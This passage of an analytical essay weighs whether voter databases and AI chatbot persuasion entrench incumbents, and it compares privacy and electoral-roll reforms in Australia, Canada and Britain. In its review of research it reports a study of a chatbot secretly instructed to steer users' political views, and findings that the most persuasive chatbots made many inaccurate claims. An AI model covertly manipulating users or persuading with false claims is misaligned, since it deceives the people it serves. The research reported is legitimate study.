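Australia's Liberal Party is another example. At the 2022 election, six independents defeated sitting Liberal members, including the treasurer, Josh Frydenberg. The Liberals had a national voter database, publicly paid office staff and earlier access to the electoral roll. The independents had no established party behind them, but they had large numbers of volunteers and, in many cases, wealthy donors.

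Results like these show that data does not make incumbents unbeatable, though it may still make them harder to beat. Incumbents' victories do not prove that it does. More than 90% of members of the US House of Representatives who seek re-election usually win, but many represent safe districts, and most are better known and better funded than their challengers.

The size of the advantage matters more than its existence. All six Australian independents won with between 51% and 55% of the vote after preferences were distributed. If better data had moved one voter in a hundred from the independent to the sitting member, all six independents would still have won. Moving three in a hundred would have saved most of the sitting members.

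## Whether voter data and AI persuasion can decide elections

Campaigns can run field experiments to test whether better data helps them influence one voter in a hundred or three. They contact some voters chosen at random, leave others alone, and compare how the two groups vote or intend to vote. Because the choice was random, a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the contact.

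### Campaigning before chatbots

Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017) pooled 40 field experiments from the United States and found that, on average, campaign contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Nine new experiments in the paper also showed an average effect of zero. By the time of a general election, most Americans know the candidates' parties and have heard plenty about both candidates, so a volunteer at the door adds little. Contact did have an effect when campaigns reached voters long before the election and surveyed them soon after the contact, but the effect faded.

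In one exception, Working America, a canvassing organisation linked to American trade unions, ran experiments early in a campaign to find out which kinds of voters changed their minds after a conversation, then sent its canvassers to more voters like them. In one state, this won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing people by polling, past experience and intuition, according to a brief by Kalla and Broockman (2017).

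Persuasion scores usually come from surveys, which can identify undecided voters but not the ones a conversation would win over. Working America's advantage came from its experiments. Finding people similar to those the experiments showed were persuadable requires a voter file, but a challenger with enough money and a basic file could run the same kind of experiment.

Studies of microtargeting in 2023 and 2024 found small or inconsistent gains. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) found that matching messages to voters clearly helped on an immigration proposal but helped much less on a universal basic income. Using more than one fact about each person brought no further gain. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages in an experiment with 8,587 people. Messages tailored to the reader moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points and general ones by 6.2, but the difference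 could be due to chance. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found a modest advantage for advertisements matched to a reader's personality.

These studies mostly tested single messages. A chatbot can also answer a voter's objections, which might make a party's data about that voter more useful.

### What one conversation with an AI can do

The largest test of AI political persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in Science. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The treatment group then exchanged two to ten messages with an AI instructed to persuade them, and everyone rated the statement again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues.

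On average, the conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the AI's side, and 15.2 points if they had initially disagreed with it. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written. In one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

The researchers also tested whether personal data made the models more persuasive. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and explanation of it. Others were trained on conversations that included nine further facts about each person, such as age, ideology and party. On average, models with personal data moved opinion 0.43 points more than models without it. No method of using personal data added more than one point in any experiment.

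Facts and evidence helped much more. Telling a model to use them added 2.3 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as possible, and conditions with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. A challenger can look up hospital waiting times as easily as an incumbent can. But nearly 30% of the claims in the most persuasive set-ups were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

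The choice of model also mattered more than personal data. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. So a campaign with a persuasive general-purpose model could beat one with a weaker model and a detailed file on every voter.

### Conversations about candidates

Changing someone's opinion about a policy does not necessarily change their vote. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) report experiments they ran before three national elections. They randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Participants rated their preference from 0 (firmly for one candidate) to 100 (firmly for the other) and said how they would vote.

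| Election | Participants | Difference in preference (points) | Difference in intended vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

These figures come from comparing people who spoke to opposing chatbots, so they overstate what either chatbot achieved alone. Before-and-after comparisons give a better idea of each chatbot's effect. The share of participants intending to vote for Kamala Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share for Mark Carney rose by 5.0 points after one with the pro-Carney chatbot.

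Even in the United States, likely Trump voters who spoke to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of video advertisements in 2016 and 2020, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

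Americans probably moved least because they already had firm views on Donald Trump and Harris. In a smaller experiment with about 500 people, Lin and colleagues also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents of the measure moved almost 15 points towards supporting it. If AI persuasion works best on unfamiliar subjects, it could have more effect in district elections, where many voters know little about the challenger, than in a presidential race. That effect could help or hurt the challenger.

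Some participants in Poland spoke to a chatbot that did not personalise its arguments. It was 1.6 points less persuasive than the standard one, but the margin of error runs from 6 points less to about 3 points more, so the sample was too small to tell whether personalisation made a difference. Removing facts and evidence from the chatbot's arguments reduced its persuasive effect by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland, more than half of the effect in both countries.

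Personal data had a clearer effect on intention to vote in one group. The standard chatbot raised the stated likelihood of voting among supporters of the Polish candidate Rafał Trzaskowski by 4.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the gain disappeared without personalisation. Supporters of his opponent, Karol Nawrocki, showed no similar gain. This is one result among many comparisons, but influencing turnout is a major use of party databases. The American chatbots also tried to discourage opposing supporters from voting, with no significant effect.

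Two smaller studies disagree about the value of personal data. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message on controversial American issues. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran debates with 900 participants and found that GPT-4 had a clear advantage over human opponents only when it knew basic facts about the person it was debating.

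That study is the best evidence for the incumbent's advantage, but it used facts such as age, education and political affiliation. Any campaign that can buy data or knock on doors could get much of this information. The debates also had a fixed format, and the participants had signed up to take part.

### Getting voters to talk

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for the next eight weeks.

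The first group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation about the payment at the end.

The secret arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point if the question had been a ballot measure, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points. The margin of error around the one-point estimate includes zero, although the effect on the wider opinion scale was barely statistically significant.

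The chatbot in the secret campaign raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to prompt it, and four in ten users never encountered it. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but their views shifted no more. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

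A party does not control the chatbots people use every day, so it would need an AI company's help to run a campaign like this. The result matters to parties mainly because it shows that very persuasive conversations have little effect on an election if few voters have them.

In 2026, some American campaigns used AI to hold text-message conversations with voters. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, offering a chatbot to answer their questions. A little over 10,000 people, or about 1%, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, but the group's figures measure messages and replies, not whether the chatbot won any votes.

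The company that built the chatbot says the chatbot drew only on material from the group. This restriction should reduce the risk of false claims, but it may make a chatbot less persuasive than the experimental ones, which could use any fact they had learned.

Another texting company, Vector Political, said it had sent 2.5 million texts by the summer and held between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, also about 1%. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a partner at the company gave a higher response rate of 5–10%, and said 10–20% of those who responded exchanged ten or more texts. Together, these figures imply sustained conversations with 0.5–2% of the people contacted, close to the other estimates.

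*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports two survey experiments in which AI persuasion cost an estimated $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Traditional methods could reach more people, however. At those prices, persuading 500 voters with AI would cost a campaign at most $37,500, if it could get enough people to talk to the chatbot.

### A district of 100,000 voters

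In a hypothetical district where 100,000 people vote, an incumbent and a challenger use the same chatbot. The incumbent has a detailed voter database, while the challenger has little more than the electoral roll and some phone numbers.

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- **Contact rate.** Each campaign holds conversations with 1% of voters, the rate in the texting campaigns. A more generous version uses 10%.
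- **Effect size.** The incumbent's chatbot wins five extra votes per 100 conversations, the figure for the pro-Carney chatbot in Canada. The American figure was about two.
- **Decay.** If the conversation takes place a month before polling day, 40% of the effect is left, as in the British experiments.
- **Value of data.** Personal data adds half a vote per 100 conversations, slightly more than the 0.43 points in the British experiments, so the challenger's chatbot wins 4.5 votes instead of five.

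At a 1% contact rate, the incumbent talks to 1,000 people and wins 50 votes, while the challenger wins 45, so the incumbent's better data adds five votes. If the conversations happen a month before polling day, the totals fall to 20 and 18, and the better data adds two.

Besides tailoring what the chatbot writes, better data could help the incumbent reach more people, for example by supplying phone numbers that the challenger lacks. It could also identify voters who are easier to persuade. The last row of the table adds Working America's extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations to the incumbent's five.

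| How the incumbent uses the data | Incumbent's votes | Challenger's votes | Gap | Gap after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To tailor conversations; both reach 1% | 50 | 45 | 5 | 2 |
| To tailor conversations; both reach 10% | 500 | 450 | 50 | 20 |
| To tailor conversations and reach 10%, while the challenger reaches 5% | 500 | 225 | 275 | 110 |
| To tailor conversations and find persuadable voters; both reach 10% | 1,060 | 450 | 610 | 244 |

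For comparison, Trump won Wisconsin in 2024 by fewer than 30,000 votes, less than one percentage point, according to Fortune (2025). A one-point margin in this district would be 1,000 votes. A voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so the gaps in the table could change the margin by up to twice their size.

Even after doubling, only the 610-vote gap would overturn a margin of 1,000, and only if the conversations took place shortly before polling day. That row is also the least certain, because it combines an AI's effect with a gain that human canvassers made in one state, and the figure comes from a brief meant to show what good targeting can do.

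Tailoring alone could hardly decide a race with 100,000 voters. If both campaigns talked to all of them on the eve of the election, the incumbent's data would gain the incumbent 500 votes. Even if all 500 came from the challenger, they would only cancel a one-point lead.

The Polish estimate for personalisation is larger, at 1.6 points. Using it instead of half a point would raise the tailoring gap at a 10% contact rate from 50 votes to 160, which is still well short of a one-point margin but would be enough in a few districts. In Canada's 2025 election, a recount put the Liberals one vote ahead in Terrebonne, Quebec, and the party finished three seats short of a majority. Small advantages can therefore matter when a parliament is closely divided, although nobody can know in advance which districts will be closest.

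### The difference between campaigns

Whether AI persuasion entrenches an incumbent depends on the difference between the votes each campaign gains from it, not on the total number of votes it moves. In the example with a 10% contact rate, the incumbent's chatbot wins 500 votes. The incumbent would keep that whole advantage if the challenger had no chatbot, but only 50 votes of it if the challenger used the same one.

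In this example, access to AI is therefore worth about ten times as much as the data. A better model could also matter more than better data. If the 3.5-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o carried over to votes, it would be worth 350 votes at the same contact rate. This gives some reason to worry about governments getting stronger AI than their opponents, but it does not make that more likely.

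So far, challengers have been able to use AI too. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat who used AI chatbots to text voters while trying to unseat Riley Moore, a Republican congressman from West Virginia. Experts told NPR that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats. If so, the early gap in adoption may have depended more on the parties' attitudes to AI than on who held office.

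The incumbent's remaining advantage lies mainly in contacting more people and choosing them better, which matters most against independents and new parties. AI might widen this advantage by using canvassing notes to identify wavering voters. This might be the way AI and voter data reinforce each other most, but it has the least evidence because none of the persuasion experiments tested it. They measured how well an AI persuades the people it is given.

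### Limits of the evidence

Participants in the large experiments were paid, and many were used to answering surveys. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025). Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In a real campaign, voters can ignore a text, and those who reply may already care about politics and have firm views.

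Voters who do start talking to an AI may keep going, though. Hackenburg and colleagues let participants stop after two exchanges and still be paid, yet the persuasive conversations lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes on average.

Almost all the results are opinions or intentions that participants stated minutes after the conversation. Before polling day, a voter will also hear from the other side, watch the news and talk to friends. The experiments that followed up waited only about a month, whereas a party can contact the same voter throughout a four-year term. Velez and colleagues, who come closest to testing repeated contact, surveyed participants weekly and found no clear sign that the effect grew over eight weeks. However, their messages were brief and covert, unlike a series of open conversations about a voter's own concerns.

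AI has also improved since most of the tests. Hackenburg and colleagues used models available by May 2025, and estimated that training a model with ten times the computing power would make it 1.6 points more persuasive. In a separate survey experiment for the 2026 study, one conversation with Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinion on a universal basic income by 0.82 standard deviations, and one with DeepSeek V3.2 moved it by 0.56. Better models should win more votes per conversation, but the gap between campaigns will widen only if one side gets them first or uses them better.

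Published results from live campaigns are scarce. Vector Political's partner told NPR that clients did not want to go public, partly to protect their methods and partly because they were unsure how voters would react. Most of the available figures come from companies selling the service and are counts of texts and conversations. To estimate the effect on votes, a campaign would need to leave a random group of voters uncontacted and compare them afterwards with those it contacted, as Working America did.

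Researchers also cannot see the data that parties hold. In the experiments, a chatbot had a few facts about a person and sometimes that person's own account of their views. A party's file may contain years of canvassing notes, purchased data and letters to an MP, so the experiments could understate what personal data adds. They could also overstate it, because few parties have voters' own explanations of their opinions, and many of the British voters who obtained their files reported errors in them.

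Voters who have a right to see their files, as in Britain, can at least pass them to researchers. Parties are best placed to find out how useful their data is, since they can run experiments on their own voters, but ordinary privacy law would not make them publish the results.

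## Which reforms would bind parties without favouring those in office

In the example district, the incumbent gained most from data that supplied phone numbers the challenger lacked or identified the voters easiest to persuade. A reform could reduce that advantage by limiting the voter data established parties can hold, but could increase it by making new data harder to get while letting those parties keep their old files.

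Reformers have proposed extending general privacy law to parties, attaching a short list of duties to the exemption, writing a separate regime into election law, relying on codes of practice, and changing who receives the electoral roll. The proposals differ in who would enforce them, whether voters could see the data held on them, whether they would cover AI profiling, what they would cost a small party, and how easily the governing party could manipulate them.

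### Ending the exemption outright

The ALRC's 2008 recommendation was the most complete. It would have ended the exclusion of registered parties from Australia's Privacy Act and repealed section 7C, which exempts representatives, contractors and volunteers. To protect political speech, the ALRC proposed a clause stating that the Act would not apply where it infringed the implied freedom of political communication. It also proposed that the data regulator publish guidance for parties before the change took effect. In 2009 the government replied to 197 of the 295 recommendations. It deferred those on the exemptions to a second response, which it never issued.

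The Canadian groups and experts who wrote to federal party leaders on 17 June 2026 wanted Parliament to act before the next federal election. In the CCLA's letter, they asked it to bind parties and their agents to the privacy principles that businesses and government already follow, a change also sought in House of Commons petition e-7237. They also asked Parliament to repeal Bill C-4 and reject Bill C-25, which became law the next day.

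In Alberta, OpenMedia and its co-signatories asked the government to extend the provincial privacy act to parties, constituency associations, candidates, and people seeking a nomination or party leadership. The privacy commissioner could then investigate them, order remedies and impose penalties. The groups wanted the change in the next sitting of the legislature, without waiting for the police to finish investigating the voter list leak. In the autumn sitting the government instead passed Bill 44, which tightens control of the list but keeps the privacy exemption.

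All three proposals would give voters a right to see their files and an independent regulator to complain to. But neither Canadian letter mentions sitting members' constituency offices, where incumbents learn things about voters that challengers cannot. The ALRC's proposed repeal of section 7C would also have ended the exemption for representatives.

How far full coverage would reach into AI depends on how the general law defines its terms, and Australia is considering wider definitions. Under the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026), a draft released for consultation in August, an organisation would be collecting information about someone if it generated that information through its own analysis. The department's consultation paper, *Privacy Reform*, lists AI among the ways of generating information. It gives the example of a business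 that uses a customer's order for a halal meal to work out their religion and send them marketing about a religious festival. The business would be collecting sensitive information, which normally requires consent.

Political opinions are also on the draft's list of sensitive information. If Parliament passed the bill and then ended the party exemption, a party would need consent, or an exception in the Act, before predicting how someone votes. That would be stricter than British law, which does not always require parties to get consent. Australian parties would probably ask for a provision like Britain's, but even if they got one, voters could still have the right to see the predictions.

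### A shorter list of duties

The Privacy Act Review, which the Attorney-General's Department completed in 2022, proposed keeping Australia's exemption for political parties, with conditions. Registered parties would lose their blanket exclusion and share the narrower exemption for political activity in section 7C. They would have to publish a privacy policy, handle data fairly and reasonably, keep it secure, destroy it when they no longer needed it, and tell people about serious breaches. Voters could opt out of direct marketing and targeted advertising. Parties could not target people by sensitive traits such as religion or ethnicity, though they could still use political opinions and membership of a party or trade union.

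These conditions would have dealt with much of what surfaced in 2025. Trumpet of Patriots would have had to follow the breach rules after its ransomware attack, and the Liberals could not have used a "Predicted Jewish" field to target anyone. But the review did not propose giving voters a right to see their files. Parties could also have kept using persuasion scores, subject to the fairness test.

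In 2023 the government agreed, fully or in principle, to 106 of the review's 116 proposals, but only "noted" those on parties. The six schedules of the draft bill of August 2026 cover definitions, the handling of information, data security, access and erasure, research, and companies that process data for others. None deals with the party exemption.

In June 2025 Digital Rights Watch asked several politicians where they stood on the remaining reforms, and it published the replies in *Seeking Political Transparency on Promised Privacy Reforms* (2025). Senator David Shoebridge of the Greens and two independents, Senator David Pocock and Monique Ryan, supported the reforms. Julian Leeser, who leads for the Liberals on privacy, said the opposition was reviewing its policies. The communications minister replied about online safety, and the attorney-general offered a meeting. None of the published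 replies mentions the party exemption, which was not among the government-agreed reforms that the question covered.

The draft could make matters worse for independents. A small organisation already loses its exemption from the Privacy Act if it buys personal information. Under the draft, it would also lose the exemption if it accepted a free list from another organisation for direct marketing, unless the people on the list consented or legislation authorised the collection. If campaign messages count as direct marketing, an independent's campaign company that accepted a supporter list from a friendly group could come under the Act, while a registered party could accept the same list and remain exempt.

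### Duties in election law

Diane McLeod, Alberta's privacy commissioner, wants the province's general privacy act to cover parties, as McLeod's office has recommended for decades. McLeod has also proposed a law designed for elections, which the existing commissioners would enforce. Such a law could set longer deadlines for access requests during a campaign and specify when a canvasser may assume consent. Quebec has similarly applied its privacy act to provincial parties through the Election Act.

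In its annual report, released on 1 December 2026, Elections Alberta supports giving McLeod's office jurisdiction over parties, according to Calgary Dispatch's *Elections Alberta calls for voter privacy reforms and expanded investigative authority* (2026). The agency also wants stronger security requirements, rules for outside companies that handle voter data, and immediate disclosure of suspected breaches. It asks for a lower threshold for opening investigations and two years instead of one to finish them. Together, these changes would close most of the gaps the leak exposed. Voters could see their files only if the new jurisdiction came with the privacy act's right of access.

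Election law can also regulate some uses of AI. Alberta's ban on deepfakes has no exception for satire and lets the chief electoral officer have deepfakes removed, according to Elections Alberta's *Amendments to Provincial Electoral Legislation Now in Force*. The ban does not cover the scores a party computes from its voter database.

The main risk is that the governing party often rewrites election law and may weaken enforcement when it does. Alberta's New Democratic government created an independent election commissioner in 2018. The United Conservative Party (UCP) won the 2019 election, and at the end of that year it abolished the separate office and moved its work into the chief electoral officer's agency, presenting this as a way to save money. The commissioner, Lorne Gibson, had enforced the law against political allies of the new premier, Jason Kenney. David Climenhaga, a blogger who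 introduced a guest article by Gibson in 2026, thinks this was almost certainly why the office was abolished. In 2025 the UCP raised the threshold for opening an investigation, which the chief electoral officer later said had affected the handling of the leak.

A general privacy act gives some protection against a government that wants to hamper investigations of its own party, because the government would have to weaken the investigators' powers over banks and shops too, or write an obvious exception for parties. Governments do write such exceptions, as Alberta's privacy act shows, but the public can at least see them.

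### Codes of practice

In British Columbia, three parties signed a voluntary code in 2022, and by October 2026 the BCCLA was asking regulators what status the code still had. Such a code costs a small party little, but it restrains only the parties that sign it, so those that refuse may gain an advantage. British Columbia's privacy act limits that advantage because it binds every party. In Australia, no such law would back a code, and by late 2025 no party had used its right to opt in to the Privacy Act's principles.

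In 2018 Britain's ICO asked the government to legislate for a statutory code on political campaigning, which the ICO and the courts would have had to take into account. The government did not, and the ICO published guidance instead. Such guidance is still useful where parties already fall under privacy law, because campaign organisers can learn from it what a vague term such as "necessary" means in practice.

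### Alberta cuts the roll

Alberta has tried restricting what parties receive from the roll. On 17 September 2026, five months after the leak became public, the UCP government replaced names and addresses with counts of voters in each area. The change took effect a month before a referendum on whether Alberta should separate from Canada.

Gibson (2026), in *The voters list, scrutineers and the question of trust*, objected that campaigns use the voters list to see which supporters have not yet voted. Scrutineers, the observers whom campaigns send to polling places, also use it to check whether people are eligible to vote. But Gibson accepted that giving scrutineers thousands of copies could lead to another leak, and called this "a genuine dilemma".

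The opposition New Democrats went to court. The province's lawyer argued that scrutineers only observe the count and do not need detailed information about voters (Farrell, 2026, *Alberta argues voter list changes won’t impact upcoming separation referendum vote*). Premier Danielle Smith said that both elections officials and the New Democrats had called for the restrictions, but the New Democrats denied calling for them (Farrell, 2026, *Alberta’s Smith brushes off NDP voter list court battle, says legislation coming*). Their house leader, Christina Gray, said they had wanted consequences for those responsible, and that the government had waited months to act and was now putting the referendum's integrity at risk.

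On 9 October Justice John Gill ruled for the government, finding that it had the right to impose the rules and noting that they were a stopgap until it brought in legislation (Farrell, 2026, *Alberta judge rejects NDP court challenge on voter list changes*). He also agreed that they would not meaningfully undermine the referendum.

The case suggests that courts may offer little protection when a government changes access to the roll shortly before a vote. The government did not need the opposition's agreement, and the leak gave it a good reason to act.

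The restriction on what Elections Alberta could hand out applied to the UCP as well as its rivals, but it did not affect all parties equally. A party that had built its voter database from earlier lists could keep using it, whereas a party registered that autumn would have had no names. Both the UCP and the New Democrats had years of lists, so the cut probably did more to protect them from newcomers than to protect the government from the opposition.

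### Which parties qualify under Bill 44

Bill 44 restores the names but limits which parties get them. A party qualifies if it won a seat at the last general election or a later by-election, or ran candidates in at least half of the constituencies at that general election. It can also qualify during a campaign by nominating that many candidates, according to Calgary Dispatch's *Alberta proposes restricting parties' access to voter lists and new $1-million penalties* (2026). Previously, every registered party could get the list.

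Farrell (2026), in *Alberta proposes new restrictions, penalties for provincial voter list after leak*, puts the threshold at more than half of the constituencies. The difference does not matter for the last general election, because with 87 constituencies both versions require 44 candidates. The two accounts also differ on seats, which could matter. Farrell describes the test as having an elected official in the legislature. A new party started by members who left their old one would qualify for the list on that wording, but not under a test based on seats won.

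Only the UCP and the New Democrats won seats in 2023, so every other party has to rely on by-elections or the candidate test. A new party that qualifies during the campaign gets the list at most about four weeks before polling day, while established parties can use it for years. Bill 44 lets qualifying parties see who has already voted by special or advance ballot.

Qualifying parties must also pay a refundable $100,000 deposit. This costs a party that already has the money perhaps $4,000 a year in lost interest, but a party that cannot raise the deposit gets no list.

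Bill 44 would probably have kept the 2.9 million names away from the Republican Party of Alberta, which had no seat when it received them. But large parties usually have many more vendors and volunteers. Gordon McClure, the chief electoral officer, wrote in May that the agency "cannot prevent an unauthorized distribution or use" of a list once a party has it, according to factsmtr's *Elections Alberta 2026*. The heavier penalties may make all parties more careful, but the eligibility test only reduces how many parties have the list.

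The bill favours both the UCP and the New Democrats over new parties, because the New Democrats qualify for the list as easily as the UCP does. This fits Katz and Mair's theory, in which established parties tie benefits to past election results. The bill's terms give less support to the criticism made by Irfan Sabir, the New Democrats' justice critic, who accused the UCP of "changing the rules of the game to suit their needs", according to Vauxhall Advance's *Alberta bill tackles voter privacy, policing and fatality inquiries* (2026).

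The cabinet also decides when most of Bill 44 takes effect, because those parts still await proclamation. If it neither brings the new list rules into force before the temporary regulation expires at the end of the year nor extends the regulation, every registered party could apparently ask for the full list again.

Elections Alberta's own proposals would depend less on the government's choices. Voters would have to opt in before any party received their details, and the agency could withhold a list when releasing it would be against the public interest. The opt-in rule formally treats parties equally, but if few voters opted in, newcomers would get a very short list while established parties would still have the addresses they already held.

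| Reform | Who enforces it | Can voters see their file? | Does it reach AI profiling? | Cost to a small party | Can the governing party bend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full privacy law | Data regulator | Yes | Yes | Moderate, mostly fixed | Through appointments, budgets or a new exemption |
| Separate regime in election law | Data regulator, election agency or both | If the law says so | If the law covers predictions | Moderate; the law can adjust it | Fairly easily, by amending election law |
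| Australia's 2022 list of duties | Data regulator | No | Partly; it bars targeting by some sensitive traits | Fairly low | Through appointments, budgets or a new exemption |
| Voluntary code | No one, unless a law stands behind it | Only under existing law | Only if the code covers it | Low | Any party can ignore it |
| Alberta's Bill 44 | Election authorities | No | No | High; $100,000 deposit | Yes; it sets the tests and the start date |
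| Opt-in electoral roll | Election agency | No | No | Little money, but fewer contacts | Less easily, since voters decide |

Full privacy law serves voters best on these questions. Its weakness is that a government could appoint a partisan regulator and use the law against its opponents.

### Who chooses the enforcer

The Canadian groups want the federal Privacy Commissioner to oversee the parties. Bill C-36, the federal privacy bill, would move enforcement to a commission appointed by the cabinet, which has started a dispute about independence.

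A commission could have advantages. Under Canada's current commercial privacy law, the Privacy Commissioner can investigate and recommend but cannot fine a company or order it to comply. A body with stronger powers would be harder to ignore, and an organisation under investigation might get a fairer hearing if the investigator did not also decide the penalty.

Cabinet appointments to the commission matter less when it regulates banks, because ministers seldom have an electoral reason to punish one bank and spare another, but they would have such a reason with parties. If Parliament put parties under the new law without changing how the commission is appointed, ministers would choose the people who investigate their opponents. The current arrangement is safer on this point because the Privacy Commissioner's appointment needs the approval of both houses.

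British Columbia has the strongest safeguard of this kind. Its legislature can recommend a privacy commissioner only after a special committee of members has agreed unanimously on the candidate, so the government cannot impose one on the opposition. McEvoy, who was appointed under this rule, found fault with all three parties that had seats at the time, though parties could conceivably use such a veto to choose somebody harmless.

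A unanimous committee still leaves out parties with no seats. Fixed terms and published reasons for opening or closing a case would give them some protection. So would auditing every party over the same period, as the ICO did with seven British parties in 2019. The regulator could also hold back findings during a campaign unless voters needed them urgently, for example after a breach.

### What compliance costs a small party

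OpenMedia says in its letter that the duties it wants are not "onerous". This is more plausible for large parties, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose that writing policies, training volunteers and answering requests cost any party at least $50,000 a year. That would be 10% of the budget of a party that raises $500,000, but 0.25% for one that raises $20 million.

Other costs grow with the amount of data. A party that keeps only its members' names and some canvassing notes has less to secure and explain, and fewer predictions to justify, than a party with hundreds of data fields on every voter. A law that covers everyone can therefore cost established parties far more in total and still take a larger share of a small party's budget.

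Privacy laws do not always give small parties the relief they offer other small organisations. As adopted in 2016, the GDPR excuses organisations with fewer than 250 employees from some record-keeping, but not if they handle data on political opinions. Australia's law would be more generous to small parties if Parliament ended the party exemption but kept the small-business exemption. A party with a turnover of $3 million or less could then still be outside the Privacy Act unless it traded in personal information. Many small parties would be better off under that arrangement than under Alberta's deposit.

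Little evidence suggests that privacy law keeps new parties out. The Conservative Party of British Columbia won no seats in 2020 and 44 of 93 in 2024, and the province's privacy act applied to it throughout. In Hungary, Tisza went from obscurity to government within about two years under the GDPR. Compliance costs did not stop either party, but neither case is a clean test, because the British Columbia party gained several members who had already won seats for BC United, and nobody knows how fully either party complied.

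Parliament could reduce the fixed cost by having the regulator supply a standard privacy policy and training materials free of charge. Scaling penalties to a party's size, as Matt Hatfield suggests, would also help. The heaviest duties, such as regular audits, could apply only to parties with more than a certain number of voter records. The count would have to exclude the electoral roll, since any party that received it would otherwise have millions of records on its first day. Counting only voters about whom a party has added information would limit the audits to the largest databases.

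### Safeguards against the incumbent's advantage

A fixed start date after the next election would stop a government from timing a new law to hurt its rivals. It would also give small parties time to prepare, as the ALRC intended when it asked for guidance first. But established parties could use the delay to collect as much data as possible.

The rules for old data therefore matter as much as the date. Australia's draft bill would apply its new definition of sensitive information to records that an organisation already holds, but its new definition of "collects" only to information collected after the change. If a law ending the party exemption copied that approach, an established party might keep predictions about voters' politics that it had made without their consent, while a new party would need consent to make the same predictions. Requiring every party to get consent for old predictions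 or delete them within a year would remove this advantage, though the regulator would have to audit databases to check compliance.

Sunset clauses, which end a provision on a set date unless legislators renew it, can help or harm depending on what expires. Under the one that Canada's House of Commons rejected in March 2026, parties would have had to defend their exemption in public after three years to keep it. If the clause applied to the parties' duties instead, those in office could free themselves by doing nothing. It is safer for ordinary privacy law to apply when a special provision lapses.

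Access to the electoral roll needs a separate reform, since an independent may wait years longer than a sitting member for the same names. Election authorities could give the list to every contender on the same day, or withhold it from everyone until a set number of weeks before polling day. For a fixed-date election, they could release it months ahead, with security conditions based on how many people will use the list rather than how many seats the party won last time. Sitting members would still need some way to contact constituents between elections, so banning them from campaigning with the list during that period might be more realistic than taking it away.

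The safeguard aimed most directly at incumbents is a barrier between constituency casework and the party's voter database. Britain already requires representatives to get consent before adding people they have helped to a newsletter list. A stricter rule would bar their offices from recording constituents' requests in a campaign database at all, and let the data regulator inspect both systems. It would have to bind legislators as well as parties to be effective. The privacy acts of British Columbia and New Zealand exempt legislators' official work, so even a country that copied one of these broader laws would have to add this rule.
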